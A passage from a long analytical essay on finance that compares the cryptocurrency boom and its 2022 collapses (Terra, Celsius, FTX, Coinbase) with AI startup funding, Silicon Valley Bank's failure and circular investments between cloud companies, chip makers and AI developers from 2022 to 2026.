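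Howell, Niessner and colleagues (2020), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, studied more than 1,500 token sales that together raised $12.9 billion, an average of less than $9 million each. They counted an issuer as successful if it avoided failure and added employees. Success was more common among issuers that disclosed more about themselves, showed signs of quality and committed credibly to the project, for instance by having founders agree to receive tokens only gradually. These are associations, and able founders may be more willing to disclose. Using a method meant to isolate cause, they also found that listing a token on an exchange raised the issuer's employment.

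The Federal Reserve raised its rate seven times between March 2017 and December 2018, by 1.75 points in all. Bitcoin's price rose about fourteenfold in 2017, when the Fed made three of those increases, and fell by about three quarters in 2018, when it made the other four. Rising rates therefore did not prevent the boom, and they were only one of several possible causes of its end. The SEC had warned in July 2017 that some tokens were securities, which companies generally cannot sell to the public without registering them. It later sued the messaging company Telegram, which had raised $1.7 billion and agreed in a 2020 settlement to return $1.2 billion. Buyers could also see that few of the promised services had appeared.

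### Venture money followed token prices

Venture funds bought shares in cryptocurrency companies, and sometimes their tokens. The table's venture figures up to 2024 are worldwide and come from PitchBook's *Q2 2025 Crypto VC Trends* (2025). The 2025 figures come from *Crypto and Blockchain Venture Capital*, a report by Galaxy, a financial firm that trades and invests in cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin prices are approximate.

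| Year | Policy rate at year end | Bitcoin at year end (dollars) | Venture investment ($ billion) | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.5–0.75% | 1,000 | 1.2 | 290 |
| 2017 | 1.25–1.5% | 14,000 | 2.2 | 512 |
| 2018 | 2.25–2.5% | 3,700 | 5.4 | 1,298 |
| 2019 | 1.5–1.75% | 7,200 | 3.3 | 1,035 |
| 2020 | 0–0.25% | 29,000 | 4.2 | 1,072 |
| 2021 | 0–0.25% | 46,000 | 24.3 | 2,932 |
| 2022 | 4.25–4.5% | 16,500 | 30.3 | 3,543 |
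| 2023 | 5.25–5.5% | 42,000 | 9.8 | 1,998 |
| 2024 | 4.25–4.5% | 93,000 | 10.7 | 2,031 |
| 2025 | 3.5–3.75% | 88,000 | 20.0 | 1,660 |

Other counts differ because cryptocurrency companies are hard to define. Galaxy's *2021* (2022) counted $33.8 billion of funding in 2021, which Galaxy's *2022* lowered to $31 billion. Khatri (2024), in *The Funding*, a newsletter from the cryptocurrency news site The Block, gave $29 billion for 2021 and $33.3 billion for 2022. In all the counts, funding multiplied in 2021 and fell by about two thirds in 2023.

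Yearly venture investment peaked in 2018 and 2022, each time the year after bitcoin reached its high (December 2017 and November 2021). Funds that raise money during a boom go on investing it for a while. In the first quarter of 2022, investment hit a record of nearly $13 billion although bitcoin was falling. Galaxy's *Crypto & Blockchain Venture Capital* (2022) pointed to the large sums that funds still had to invest and to their belief that prices would not stay low. By the last quarter, investment had fallen to $2.7 billion.

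Venture funds for cryptocurrency raised more than $33 billion in 2022, up from $19.4 billion the year before, so a lack of money cannot explain that drop. Their managers chose to hold money back, as dot-com fund managers had done in 2001 and 2002.

At the end of 2021, investors valued the median cryptocurrency startup at $70 million before new investment, compared with $29 million for startups in general. Sixty-nine rounds of more than $100 million made up about two thirds of the money cryptocurrency startups raised that year. Some of the money in these rounds came from late-stage investors who had also funded Uber and WeWork.

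Interest rates rose equally for every startup in 2022 and 2023, but funding for cryptocurrency companies fell 68 percent in 2023, more than twice the yearly decline that Ma and Zimmermann report for all venture investment. The difference must come from something particular to cryptocurrency, probably the fall in token prices and the bankruptcies of 2022.

Token prices recovered despite high interest rates. Bitcoin more than doubled in 2023, while the policy rate rose above 5 percent, and doubled again in 2024. Venture funding for cryptocurrency startups barely changed in those two years. Galaxy attributes the lag to fading interest in blockchain games and digital art, competition from AI startups for investors' money, and higher interest rates. Some institutions also found it easier to buy a bitcoin fund traded on a stock exchange than to commit money to startups for a decade.

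The same explanations recur in 2026. *Crypto Venture Investment Fell 20% to $4.5 Billion in the Third Quarter* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo, reports Galaxy's figure of $14.5 billion for the first nine months, close to the pace of 2025. Only three new cryptocurrency venture funds raised money in the third quarter, the fewest since 2019. Galaxy cited rising government bond yields and investors' attention to the planned stock market listings of AI developers.

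A few large companies now receive most of the money. Khatri (2026), in *The Funding*, counted just over 300 deals from January to early August, down nearly 64 percent from a year earlier, while the amount invested fell only 13 percent. The average deal size therefore rose from about $11 million to about $27 million. Two of the largest rounds went to Kalshi and Polymarket, where customers bet on future events.

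### How much interest rates move token prices

*The Crypto Cycle and US Monetary Policy* (Che, Copestake and colleagues, 2023), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates the effect of US interest rates on token prices. It uses daily prices from January 2018 to March 2023 for seven tokens that made up about 75 percent of the market, and extracts the movement they had in common. This "crypto factor" explains about 80 percent of the variation in the seven prices, while the equivalent factor for global share prices explains only about 20 percent. Spreading money across several tokens therefore reduces an investor's risk much less than spreading it across the shares of many companies.

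The economists then estimated how this factor moves after a change in US monetary policy, using a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its own recent past and that of all the others. The variables include the gap between long and short Treasury yields, the dollar, oil, gold, expected swings in share prices, and world share prices. Instead of the official policy rate, they used a "shadow" rate that can fall below zero, because the Federal Reserve was also buying bonds while its official rate was stuck near zero. They assumed, plausibly, that the Federal Reserve does not react to token prices from one day to the next, and reversing the order of the variables gave similar results.

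A one-point rise in the shadow rate lowered the crypto factor by 0.15 standard deviations over the following two weeks and the share price factor by 0.1. A standard deviation is a much larger percentage move for tokens than for shares, so the gap is wider in percentage terms. The economists found no significant effect when they replaced the US rate with an average across the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. This may be because most token trading and lending is in dollars.

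The effect also depends on how much of the trading is done by institutions. US policy had no significant effect on token prices when their share was small, and a clear effect when it was large. Institutional trading on cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about $25 billion in the second quarter of 2020 to more than $450 billion a year later. The economists' explanation is that institutions hold both shares and tokens and face limits on how much they may lose. When a rate increase lowers the value of their holdings, they move closer to those limits and sell some of their risky assets. *The Crypto Cycle and Institutional Investors*, a later version of the paper by Copestake, Furceri and Terracciano, reached the same conclusion.

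Che and colleagues also considered whether thin trading explained the tokens' response to interest rates, since thinly traded assets can react more strongly. But the most and least traded tokens responded alike, and the market as a whole became more sensitive to rates as trading grew.

The evidence for the link to institutions comes from a single episode, because they arrived during the pandemic, along with huge swings in monetary policy and a surge in trading by individuals. The data begin in January 2018, so they cover the end of the token-sale boom but not its rise. Daily moves in world share prices explain only about 5 percent of the daily variation in the crypto factor. Higher rates clearly push token prices down, but the estimates cannot show how much of the 2022 fall they caused.

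The total value of all tokens fell nearly 73 percent between the November 2021 peak and late December 2022, according to S&P Global (2022). The peak came four months before the first interest rate increase, though investors were already expecting rates to rise. A series of company failures caused some of the later losses.

### Terra, Celsius and Three Arrows

Terraform Labs, a company run by Do Kwon, issued TerraUSD, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Most such "stablecoins" hold dollars or Treasury bills in reserve, but TerraUSD depended mainly on a second token, Luna. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna. If TerraUSD slipped to 95 cents, traders could buy it, swap it for Luna and earn five cents, and their buying pushed the price back up.

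This worked only while people wanted Luna. Redeeming a million TerraUSD created 12,500 new Luna when Luna traded at $80 but a million when it traded at $1, and selling the new Luna lowered the price further.

People held TerraUSD largely because Anchor, a lending service on Terra's network, paid almost 20 percent a year on it. By the spring of 2022 Anchor held about $14 billion of deposits, which cost it about $2.7 billion a year in interest. Borrowers paid Anchor much less than that, and Terra's backers subsidized part of the difference. Like the invented company Sieve, Anchor lost money on every customer. In May 2022 large holders began to withdraw, TerraUSD fell below a dollar, and redemptions flooded the market with Luna. The two tokens lost roughly $40 billion in value within about a week.

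Customers next lost confidence in Celsius, a lender that had advertised up to 17 percent interest on cryptocurrency deposits. It had lent out some of their tokens and put others into investments it could not sell quickly. Celsius froze withdrawals on June 12, 2022, and filed for bankruptcy a month later, owing its users about $4.7 billion. Its filing showed that it owed about $1.2 billion more than it owned.

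Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund, had bought about $200 million of Luna and borrowed heavily to hold other tokens. This borrowing put its lenders in danger too. For example, a fund that buys tokens with $100 million of its own money and $200 million of borrowed money loses all its own money once prices fall by a third. If prices fall 73 percent, as the whole market did, its tokens are worth $81 million, which is $119 million less than it owes its lenders.

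Prices dropped sharply after Celsius froze withdrawals, and Three Arrows could not meet its lenders' demands for repayment. A court in the British Virgin Islands ordered its liquidation on June 27, and creditors claimed about $3.5 billion. The broker Voyager, which had lent Three Arrows more than $650 million, went bankrupt a week after the order. Genesis, the largest creditor, had lent it about $2.4 billion and went bankrupt the following January.

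### BlockFi and FTX

BlockFi took deposits of cryptocurrency, paid interest on them and lent them out. It lost about $80 million when Three Arrows failed. In July 2022 the exchange FTX agreed to lend it up to $400 million, with an option to buy the company. BlockFi then depended on FTX for credit, and it also kept some of its assets on the exchange and had lent money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The assets and loans together came to more than $1 billion.

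FTX looked like the strongest company in the industry. Investors including SoftBank had valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. It had issued its own token, FTT, whose holders paid lower trading fees. On November 2 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda listed assets of $14.6 billion, including about $5.8 billion of FTT, against debts of $8 billion. Without the FTT, Alameda's assets were worth about $8.8 billion by its own figures, barely more than its debts, and much of that was in other tokens that few people traded.

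The rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its FTT. The price fell, and customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion from FTX in three days. FTX could not pay because it had let Alameda use their deposits. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and BlockFi filed on November 28.

Each of these companies depended on token prices staying high, and they were also connected by loans. Celsius, Genesis, Voyager and BlockFi had all lent to Three Arrows. By contrast, a venture fund that loses its investment in one startup has no claim on the others.

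### Fraud and funding conditions

Three of the founders committed fraud. Kwon pleaded guilty in 2025 after misleading investors about how TerraUSD had recovered from an earlier fall. A trading firm had secretly bought it to restore the price. Alex Mashinsky, who ran Celsius, pleaded guilty to deceiving customers and manipulating the price of the company's token. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

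The fraud at FTX began years before interest rates rose. While prices climbed and new deposits arrived, FTX could pay anyone who withdrew, and Alameda's borrowing was easy to hide. In June 2022, after Terra's collapse, Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, and it repaid them with FTX customers' deposits. Tighter funding therefore enlarged the theft and exposed it. But the theft caused the shortfall in customers' deposits, because an honest exchange holds its customers' assets and can return them whatever their market price.

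Three Arrows and BlockFi would probably have failed without any fraud of their own. A fund that borrows to buy volatile assets cannot survive a 70 percent fall in their price, and its lenders lose money too. These ordinary failures are a more useful comparison for AI companies than the frauds, because they came from debt and the firms' dependence on one another, which can show up in company accounts.

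FTX's customers recovered more than they first expected, partly because of the AI boom. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The court-approved plan promised most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX failed, though those who held bitcoin missed its later rise in price.

### Coinbase

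Coinbase, the largest US exchange, charges a fee on each trade and keeps its customers' tokens apart from its own money. It earned a profit of $3.6 billion on revenue of $7.8 billion in 2021, then lost $2.6 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2022.

Coinbase earned money on trades in both 2021 and 2022. Individual customers traded about $535 billion in 2021 and paid fees of about 1.2 percent. In 2022 they traded about $167 billion and paid about 1.3 percent. But Coinbase had hired staff for the boom, and its operating expenses rose from $4.8 billion to $5.9 billion as trading collapsed. A company can follow something close to a profit-per-deal model and still make a large loss if it takes on fixed costs in the expectation that deals will keep coming. The 2022 loss also included more than $700 million of write-downs on tokens that Coinbase owned, and about $1.6 billion of pay in shares,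 which used no cash.

Coinbase had borrowed while interest rates were low. It raised no money from its April 2021 stock market listing, a direct listing in which existing shareholders sold their shares. In May 2021 it sold $1.4 billion of convertible bonds at 0.5 percent interest, and in September it sold $2 billion of ordinary bonds at 3.375 and 3.625 percent. The interest on all these bonds came to about $77 million a year. At 12 percent, a plausible rate for a risky company's new bonds in late 2022, it would have been about $410 million a year.

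At the end of 2022 Coinbase had about $4.4 billion in cash, more than its total debt, and none of its bonds fell due before 2026. Like Amazon in 2000 and Uber in 2019, Coinbase had raised money shortly before it became scarce, but it borrowed in its most profitable year, while the other two were losing money when they raised theirs. Coinbase cut about 2,000 jobs in two rounds and made a small profit in 2023.

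Higher interest rates helped Coinbase, which receives part of the interest that Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, earns on the Treasury bills and deposits backing the token. Coinbase's income from this arrangement rose from about $250 million in 2022 to about $690 million in 2023.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of the cryptocurrency industry's revenue came from people trading tokens in the hope that prices would rise. Companies offering trading, investing and lending received about 42 percent of the industry's venture money in 2021 and about half in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg's *Crypto Crashes Rattle Venture Capitalists After $19 Billion Haul* (February 2026) described an industry that grew on speculation and struggled to build businesses with lasting revenue. AI developers mostly sell help with tasks such as writing code, so a customer who saves time with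 a model has a reason to keep paying when AI shares fall. Startups that pay for AI with venture money are an exception, and resemble the dot-coms that bought advertising from one another.

Token prices also tied the industry's finances together in a way that has no exact match in AI. When prices rose, customers traded more, companies' reserves grew, and lenders accepted the same tokens as security for larger loans, all of which reversed at once when prices fell. AI companies cannot issue a currency, but some pay staff in shares or buy computing from suppliers that have invested in them. A fall in valuations would weaken those arrangements, although it would not by itself remove the companies' paying customers.

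Bitcoin mining left useful assets behind, mostly by accident. Miners compete to add entries to the blockchain, using a great deal of electricity and specialised chips that can do almost nothing else. But their sites have land, buildings and connections to the power grid, which AI data centres need. In December 2022 Galaxy Digital bought Helios, a mining site in Texas, from the struggling miner Argo for $65 million. It has since converted the site to house AI computers for CoreWeave, which itself began by mining ether. In the third quarter of 2026 Galaxy Digital made a profit of $323 million, and its growing AI data centre business added to earnings (Hunt, 2026, *Galaxy Digital swings to $323 million quarterly profit*).

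The lesson for lenders to AI companies is mixed. Cryptocurrency miners' power connections and buildings kept their value because a new industry wanted them, but their chips quickly became obsolete. AI chips can do more kinds of work than mining chips, but newer chips can still make them uncompetitive within a few years, far less time than a fibre-optic cable from the dot-com era lasts.

| Fact | 2017 to 2022 |
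|---|---|
| Policy rate | Rose from 0.5–0.75 percent to 2.25–2.5 percent during the token sales of 2017 and 2018; almost zero from March 2020 to March 2022; 4.25–4.5 percent at the end of 2022 |
| Who supplied the money | Individual buyers of tokens in 2017 and 2018, joined from 2020 by institutions, venture funds and late-stage investors |
| Source of revenue | Mostly fees and interest from people trading or borrowing against tokens |
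| Borrowing | Heavy at hedge funds and lenders, often with tokens as security; low-rate bonds at Coinbase |
| Survival | Coinbase profitable again in 2023; Terra, Celsius, Three Arrows, BlockFi and FTX all collapsed between May and November 2022 |

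## 2022 to 2025: AI funding grows while rates peak

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate eleven times between March 2022 and July 2023, from almost zero to 5.25–5.5 percent, the fastest increase in four decades. It held the rate there until September 2024, cut it by a full point before the end of that year, and made three more cuts in late 2025, bringing it to 3.5–3.75 percent. These years are a test of whether high interest rates end loss-making growth. Funding for most startups collapsed and stayed low. Funding for AI startups fell nearly as much at first, but in 2025 they raised twice what they had raised in 2021, the best year of the low-rate period.

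### AI startups and the rest

The table uses US totals for all startups and for AI startups from PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). The figures for non-AI startups are the difference between the two. PitchBook and the NVCA first published a 2021 total of $330 billion and have since revised it to $358 billion.

| Year | Policy rate at year end | AI startups ($ billion) | Other startups ($ billion) | AI deals | Other deals |
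|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0–0.25% | 109.4 | 248.8 | 4,670 | 15,000 |
| 2022 | 4.25–4.5% | 73.0 | 163.2 | 4,670 | 13,600 |
| 2023 | 5.25–5.5% | 66.2 | 102.6 | 4,421 | 11,000 |
| 2024 | 4.25–4.5% | 108.6 | 104.6 | 5,278 | 10,000 |
| 2025 | 3.5–3.75% | 222.1 | 117.3 | 5,793 | 9,000–11,000 |

In 2022, as interest rates began to rise, investment fell 33 percent in AI startups and 34 percent in other startups. In 2023 AI funding fell 9 percent, while other funding fell 37 percent. Rate cuts then did little for the other startups. They raised about as much in 2025 as in 2019, when the policy rate was 1.5 to 1.75 percent, though a dollar bought about a fifth less by 2025. Compared with 2019 instead of 2021, their funding was closer to a return to normal than a collapse.

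AI's share of venture funding depends on what counts as an AI company. Many software startups added AI features after 2022, and some were probably reclassified as AI companies without changing much else. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) uses a narrower definition and puts AI at only 7 percent of worldwide venture funding in 2023, 15 percent in 2024 and more than a quarter in 2025. PitchBook-NVCA's figures imply 39 percent for the United States in 2023. AI's share rose steeply under either definition, though its exact level is uncertain.

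Quarterly funding followed the largest AI rounds more closely than rate decisions. By early 2023 quarterly US investment had fallen more than 60 percent, according to PitchBook's *The Collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Startups worldwide raised $82 billion in the second quarter of 2024, when US rates were at their peak, according to Crunchbase data in SiliconANGLE's *Global VC funding climbs to $91B in second quarter* (2025). They raised about $70 billion in the third quarter and more than $90 billion in each of the next four. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged for most of those four quarters. The highest total, $113 billion, came in the first quarter of 2025 and included a $40 billion round for OpenAI. Without that round, the total was $73 billion. SoftBank, which led the round, paid most of its share months later.

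AI startups took 64 percent of venture deal value in the United States in the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025). In the fourth quarter, investors put $91.6 billion into about 4,500 deals, 11 of which accounted for $37.4 billion. The eight largest deals were all in AI companies, including $15 billion for Anthropic.

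### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from startups and venture funds and lent to both. During the boom its customers deposited far more than it could lend, so it bought long-term bonds that paid low fixed rates. These bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent is worth about 80 dollars per 100 dollars of face value once new bonds pay 4 percent. A bank can wait for its bonds to mature if depositors don't withdraw their money, but startups that could no longer raise new rounds were spending their deposits.

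On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. Most deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so thousands of startups went into the weekend without the cash to pay their staff. The government then guaranteed all the deposits, and the regional bank First Citizens bought the loans.

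Silicon Valley Bank had $6.7 billion of loans to startups outstanding, according to Fortune (2023). The finance professors Yael Hochberg and Sabrina Howell, in Analysis Group's *Venture Debt and the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, describe it as perhaps the dominant lender in this business. A startup without profits can borrow mainly because its lender expects venture investors to fund it again, so these loans become riskier when funding rounds become scarce. The bank also lent heavily to venture funds, which let them pay for a deal immediately and collect the money from their own investors later.

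Startups took out 21 percent fewer loans in 2023 than in 2022. But loans had already fallen 15 percent in 2022, and funding rounds fell 16 percent in 2023, so Silicon Valley Bank's failure probably explains only a small part of the drop. Amias Gerety, a partner at the venture firm QED, argued in PYMNTS's *A Venture Debt Deficit Was Coming, SVB Collapse or Not* that lenders were reassessing risk and that loans would have become scarcer and more expensive even if the bank had survived.

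When startup lending recovered, it was concentrated in fewer, larger loans. Startups borrowed $42.0 billion through 1,641 loans in 2021 and $62.4 billion through 943 loans in 2025, so the average loan grew from about $26 million to $66 million. The typical young company did not get larger loans. In 2025 the median loan to an early-stage company was about $3 million, while the average was $51 million. Private lenders that charge more than banks took over part of the business, and by 2023 investors were coming to treat startup loans as a branch of private credit, according to PitchBook's *Takeaways From the Venture Debt Conference* (2023).

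### Valuations and down rounds

AI startups also raised money at higher valuations than other startups. *State of Private Markets* (Walker, 2026) reports that among US companies that keep their share records with Carta, the median AI startup's valuation in 2025 was 38 percent above the median for other startups at Series A and 193 percent above it at Series E and later. The premium is widest where a few famous companies dominate. In PitchBook-NVCA's data for 2025, the median AI startup was worth $46 million before new investment and the median life sciences startup $40 million, but the averages were $1.19 billion and $158 million.

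Fewer than 14 percent of funding rounds in the last quarter of 2025 were down rounds, which value a company lower than its previous round did. This was the lowest share in three years, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets*. The figure covers only companies that managed to raise money, so it doesn't by itself show a general recovery. Carta counted 4,859 rounds in 2025, 41 percent below the 2021 peak, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Fundraising Rises in 2025*. PitchBook-NVCA found that 41 percent of private companies valued at $1 billion or more had not raised money since 2022 or earlier.

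Startups that don't raise new funding keep their old valuation on paper, but buyers of their existing shares pay less than that valuation implies. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* finds an average discount of 19.4 percent in 2025 for startups that last raised in 2023. The discount is 52 percent for those that last raised in 2022 and 68 percent for those that last raised in 2021, according to *2025 Annual Report* (2026), a digest of the same data. Of the 17 companies worth $1 billion or more that went public in 2025, 14 did so below their last private valuation. Most leading AI companies had raised money recently, so few still had a 2021 valuation that they would later have to lower.

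### Why investors spared AI

Investors may have expected much higher profits from AI. If the whole 5.25-point increase in the policy rate had been added to their required return for ten years, raising it from 25 to 30.25 percent, a profit due in ten years would have lost 34 percent of its present value. Investors would then have had to expect 51 percent more profit to pay the old price, or 13 percent more if they expected the higher rates to last only three years. Changes in expectations of that size are plausible after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies' spending on generative AI grew from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $37 billion in 2025, according to an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic.

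The timing fits this explanation, since AI funding fell along with other funding until ChatGPT appeared. The breadth of the recovery fits it too. There were 24 percent more AI deals in 2025 than in 2021, which a handful of giant rounds could not explain. Dot-com investors also had high expectations, though, and their willingness to pay did not show that profits would follow.

The most popular alternative explanation is investment by large technology companies. They had plenty of cash, which earns more when rates rise, and unlike venture funds, they did not need to raise money from pension funds first. Venture fundraising in the United States fell from $223 billion in 2022 to $66 billion in 2025. Rounds that included a corporate investor were worth $196.7 billion in 2025, or 58 percent of all US venture investment, although that total includes money from the other investors in those rounds.

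Corporate money does not fully explain why AI funding held up better than funding for other startups. Ma and Zimmermann largely credit Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI for AI avoiding the 2023 decline. Even without that investment, AI funding would have fallen 23 percent that year, compared with 37 percent elsewhere. Corporate investors made the largest rounds possible, and the deals they joined accounted for about two thirds of AI funding. But those were only about a fifth of AI deals, and other investors funded most of the companies.

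State-backed funds supplied money that depends more on oil revenue and trade surpluses than on US interest rates. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and Qatar's state fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025. Abu Dhabi investors had also bought the largest part of FTX's stake in Anthropic. The deals that such funds joined accounted for between 15 and 20 percent of the money in US venture deals. But they were fewer than 1 percent of all deals, so state-backed funds cannot explain why Series A investors paid more for AI startups.

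Cloud credits, which are prepaid rights to computing, make the funding totals larger than the cash that changed hands. If a cloud company invests $10 billion as $3 billion in cash and $7 billion in credits, and the computing costs it $4 billion to provide, the investment costs it $7 billion. The credits are still valuable to the developer, which would otherwise have had to buy the computing. Credits made investing cheaper for suppliers, but suppliers still needed a reason to want the shares.

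Higher expected returns are therefore the main reason thousands of AI startups found investors while rates were high. The size of the leading developers' funding rounds depended on a few large companies, some of which also supplied the developers.

### How a supplier pays its own customer

In the dot-com boom, Lucent lent phone companies the money to buy its equipment. Cloud companies have usually bought shares in AI developers instead, and the developers have promised to rent computing from the cloud companies. The table shows the payments in a hypothetical case. A cloud company invests $100 in a developer, which must spend $80 of it on the cloud company's servers. Providing that computing costs the cloud company $50. The developer uses the computing to run a service that customers buy for $40.

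| Step | Cloud company's cash | Developer's cash | What the accounts record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company buys shares | −100 | +100 | Cloud company owns shares worth 100 |
| Developer rents computing | +80 | −80 | Cloud company has sales of 80 |
| Cloud company runs the servers | −50 | 0 | Cloud company has costs of 50 |
| Customers pay the developer | 0 | +40 | Developer has sales of 40 |
| Total | −70 | +60 | Cloud company's profit is 30, developer's loss is 40 |

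The cloud company reports a profit of $30 even though it has paid out $70 more than it has received. If the developer then fails and the shares become worthless, the cloud company has lost $70, not $100. Its loss is even smaller if other customers want the servers. If the developer succeeds, the cloud company has a valuable stake and a large customer.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes three such arrangements. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI since 2019, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, OpenAI had promised to spend "billions" with Microsoft. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google and at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment attached to Amazon's second $4 billion investment.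 Anthropic had therefore promised Google more than Google had invested, although it could pay over several years and out of its own sales.

Besides money, some developers received discounts much larger than certain discounts the cloud companies advertise, such as a Google offer of about 56 percent over three years. The cloud companies got access to the developers' models, a share of some revenue, and feedback on the design of their own chips. One cloud company said internally that its deal kept a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

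One cloud company has said publicly that separate teams decide on investments and negotiate cloud contracts. But the FTC's staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two decisions as linked. One company listed the large cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership.

These contracts have since grown. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. In the same agreement, Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent in the reorganised company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The commitment was about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by the time of the FTC's study, so OpenAI can meet it only with money from customers and other investors.

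### Nvidia's promise to OpenAI

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The month before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. For each gigawatt, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion and sold about $35 billion of equipment, and OpenAI would still have needed $40 billion to $50 billion from other sources.

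A letter of intent does not normally oblige anyone to pay. *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (The News International, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Huang was calling the $100 billion figure "never a commitment". *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead. Reports in July 2026 described a third arrangement, in which Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre.

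A guarantee lets Nvidia help its customer get a data centre without spending cash at first. The data centre's owner borrows to build it, and the lenders accept OpenAI as the tenant because Nvidia would pay if OpenAI did not. But Nvidia could lose far more than the $30 billion it paid for shares, and it would have to pay when OpenAI was in trouble and probably buying fewer chips. The reported guarantee is larger than Nvidia's sales of about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026.

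Chip makers also guarantee the resale value of chips. Suppose a lender takes chips worth $100 as security for a three-year loan, and the chip maker promises they will be worth at least $50 at the end. If the market price is then $20, the chip maker owes the lender $30. The Federal Reserve described such guarantees in its November 2026 report on financial stability. It also counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments at seven large technology companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The Federal Reserve thinks these companies could lose much more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

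Nvidia made a similar arrangement with Anthropic. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity, running on Nvidia's chips, from Microsoft. Anthropic received part of the investment in a funding round in February 2026.

### Is the revenue circular?

Critics charge that suppliers are buying their own sales. In the invented case, the cloud company reports $80 of sales, but the developer's customers paid only $40. Investors, including the cloud company, covered the rest. If the stock market values the cloud company on its sales, the investors' $40 counts as demand for AI. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes it hard to judge how much real demand there is. The same money can raise both companies' valuations, because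 the supplier's investment supports the developer's valuation and the resulting sales support the supplier's share price.

Defenders answer that the developers use the computing to serve people who pay for it, so the supplier is financing real production. They can also point out that even if OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion on chips within a year, that would be about 14 percent of Nvidia's sales. Lucent financed its customers partly with borrowed money and took on their debts, whereas Microsoft, Amazon and Google paid out of profits and received shares. One cloud company argued in internal documents that if the developer it supplied could not raise more money, the company could resell the computing or use it itself.

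The resale argument holds if one developer fails while others are short of computing, as they were when that document was written. It is much weaker if many developers cut back together, because they would all release capacity at once, as the owners of fibre-optic cables did in 2001. The scale argument is sound for the share purchases but not for a $250 billion guarantee. The most important factor is how quickly sales to outside customers catch up with the developers' computing bills. In the invented case, growth in customers' payments from $40 to $80 would remove the circular part without any change to the contract.

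### Hiring the founders and licensing the technology

Some developers could not raise enough to keep training larger models, and in 2024 a few of them made a new kind of deal, in which a larger company hired their founders and licensed their technology without buying the company. In March Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the chatbot company Inflection, along with most of its staff of about 70. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. It continued under a new chief executive and began selling to businesses.

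In June 2024 Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, and much of his team. Adept was building AI agents that operate other software, and had raised about $415 million. Amazon reportedly paid around $330 million to license Adept's technology. Adept faced financing risk, and said its original plan would have forced it to spend much of its attention raising money for its models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August.

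A buyer that takes a non-exclusive licence from a company and offers its staff jobs may not have to notify competition authorities, as it usually would if it acquired the whole company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority still ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it.

These deals limited investors' losses but did not bring them large gains. If Adept had passed the whole fee to its investors, they would have received about 80 cents for each dollar invested. In the hypothetical 20-company fund, an exit like Adept's for three of the twelve failures would add only $12 million to proceeds of $330 million. Still, as long as large companies have cash and want to hire the staff, the prospect of such a deal makes investors less afraid to fund a developer that may never afford its next model. Other exits were scarce. The number of venture-backed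 companies that went public through an ordinary listing fell from 198 in 2021 to 42 in 2022, and was still only 48 in 2025.

A study like the one that followed dot-com startups to 2004 would count Inflection and Adept as survivors, although their founders and most of their researchers had left.

### The period by the five comparison facts

| Fact | At the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Policy rate | 3.5–3.75 percent, after a peak of 5.25–5.5 percent from July 2023 to September 2024 |
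| Who supplied the money | Venture funds for most AI startups; large technology companies, chip makers, SoftBank and state-backed funds for the largest rounds |
| Source of revenue | Businesses and households for AI developers; for cloud companies and chip makers, partly the developers they had invested in |
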